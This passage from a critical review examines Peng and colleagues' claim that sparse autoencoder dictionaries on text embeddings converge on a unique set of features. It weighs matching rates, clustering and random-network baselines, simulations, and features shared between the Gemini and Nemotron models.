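A stricter rule, exclusive matching, counts a pair only if neither latent has another match above the threshold. The broad pet latent would fail because the dog and cat latents both match it. For dictionaries trained on different texts, exclusive matching gives match rates of 25% to 57%, almost the same as the original 26% to 59%, so competing matches explain very little of the agreement between these dictionaries. The dictionaries all have the same width, however, so the comparison doesn't test splitting. The researchers also plot exclusive matches across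 widths but don't state the percentages.

The choice of models limits the results further. An embedding is a model's final output, which other programs use to compare texts. The activations inside a language model must also support computation in later layers, and they may be organised differently. Peng and colleagues suggest testing these activations next.

### Does a unique answer support the postulate?

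The first theorem is that if representations are exact sparse sums and the inputs are rich enough, only one efficient dictionary describes them. This is not evidence that representations are such sums. Peng and colleagues also point this out, and add that so strong a conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption. Real dictionaries do vary, which gives that doubt some support.

They answer that trained dictionaries don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they are too narrow, have the wrong L0 or don't reach the best solution. This may be true, but it makes the postulate hard to refute, because matching latents count as evidence for it while mismatches can be explained away in several ways. How strongly the matches support the postulate depends on how many would occur if there were no atomic features.

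The tests so far don't show whether there is one correct set of features. If embeddings formed clusters around common topics but were not sums of a fixed list of features, different dictionaries would probably still have latents for the largest clusters, and the most common latents would persist best. Principal components are a poor comparison here because they don't identify clusters. Peng and colleagues did run k-means, a standard clustering method, on the same embeddings at four sizes. They compared how many texts each cluster or latent covers, but did not report how many cluster centres persist as the number of clusters grows. If about 70% of the centres persisted too, the result for sparse autoencoders would be little evidence that embeddings are sums of a fixed list of features.

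Networks with random weights could provide another comparison, because any persistence found in them could not come from features the network had learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on such networks still produced latents with plausible descriptions.

Peng and colleagues simulated the case where atomic features do exist, using artificial data built from 4,096 known directions in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. When the dictionaries also had eight active latents, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation in every wider dictionary, under a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the real embeddings, about 60% to 66% persisted at a width of 4,096 with a threshold of 0.7. The gap could arise because the L0 used for the real embeddings is wrong, because the real number of features is far larger, or because embeddings fit the postulate only partly.

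The reconstruction error would be a better test of the postulate itself. If a representation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, the smallest possible error falls to zero once the dictionary has M latents and K can be active. If some features vary continuously in several dimensions, the error could keep shrinking without reaching zero. M is unknown and probably very large, so a full test may not be feasible, but artificial networks with known features could show how the error should behave as the dictionary grows toward M latents.

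Even if only one set of features could describe the activations, researchers would still have to change a feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour to show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues rank claims based on such interventions near the top of their scale, well above the claim that a property can be read from the activations.

### Features shared across models

If sparse descriptions tend towards one solution, different networks might arrive at the same features. Peng and colleagues propose this as an extension of their theory. Two models would have representations

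$$f(x)=A\,z(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f'(x)=A'\,z(x)$$

with different directions, A and A′, but the same feature strengths z(x). They compare this to human languages, nearly all of which have words for concepts such as "river", "red" and "to drink". Larger models would learn a growing part of one common list, as larger dictionaries do in the recovery principle.

The widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have some features in common. The two models' embeddings differ in size, so latents were matched by the correlation of their activations on the same 89 million texts. About 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had at least 0.5. The shared latents include some very specific ones, such as latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and a group of plants called milkvetches.

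Only 8% of the latents match at the higher threshold, and 21% at the lower one. These matches also have a simpler explanation than a universal list of atoms. Both models learned to represent what texts are about, and both dictionaries were trained on nearly the same texts. A latent for mechanical bearings could appear in both dictionaries because many of those texts are about bearings. Training the two dictionaries on different collections of text would reduce this effect.

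The 8% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how well two dictionaries for the same model would match. At a width of 32,768, changing only the seed left 45% of Gemini latents without a partner, and agreement may be lower at 131,072. An 8% match with a different company's model would be impressive if two Gemini dictionaries of that width shared only 15% of their latents by activation. If they shared 60%, most of the features in each dictionary would be specific to its model.
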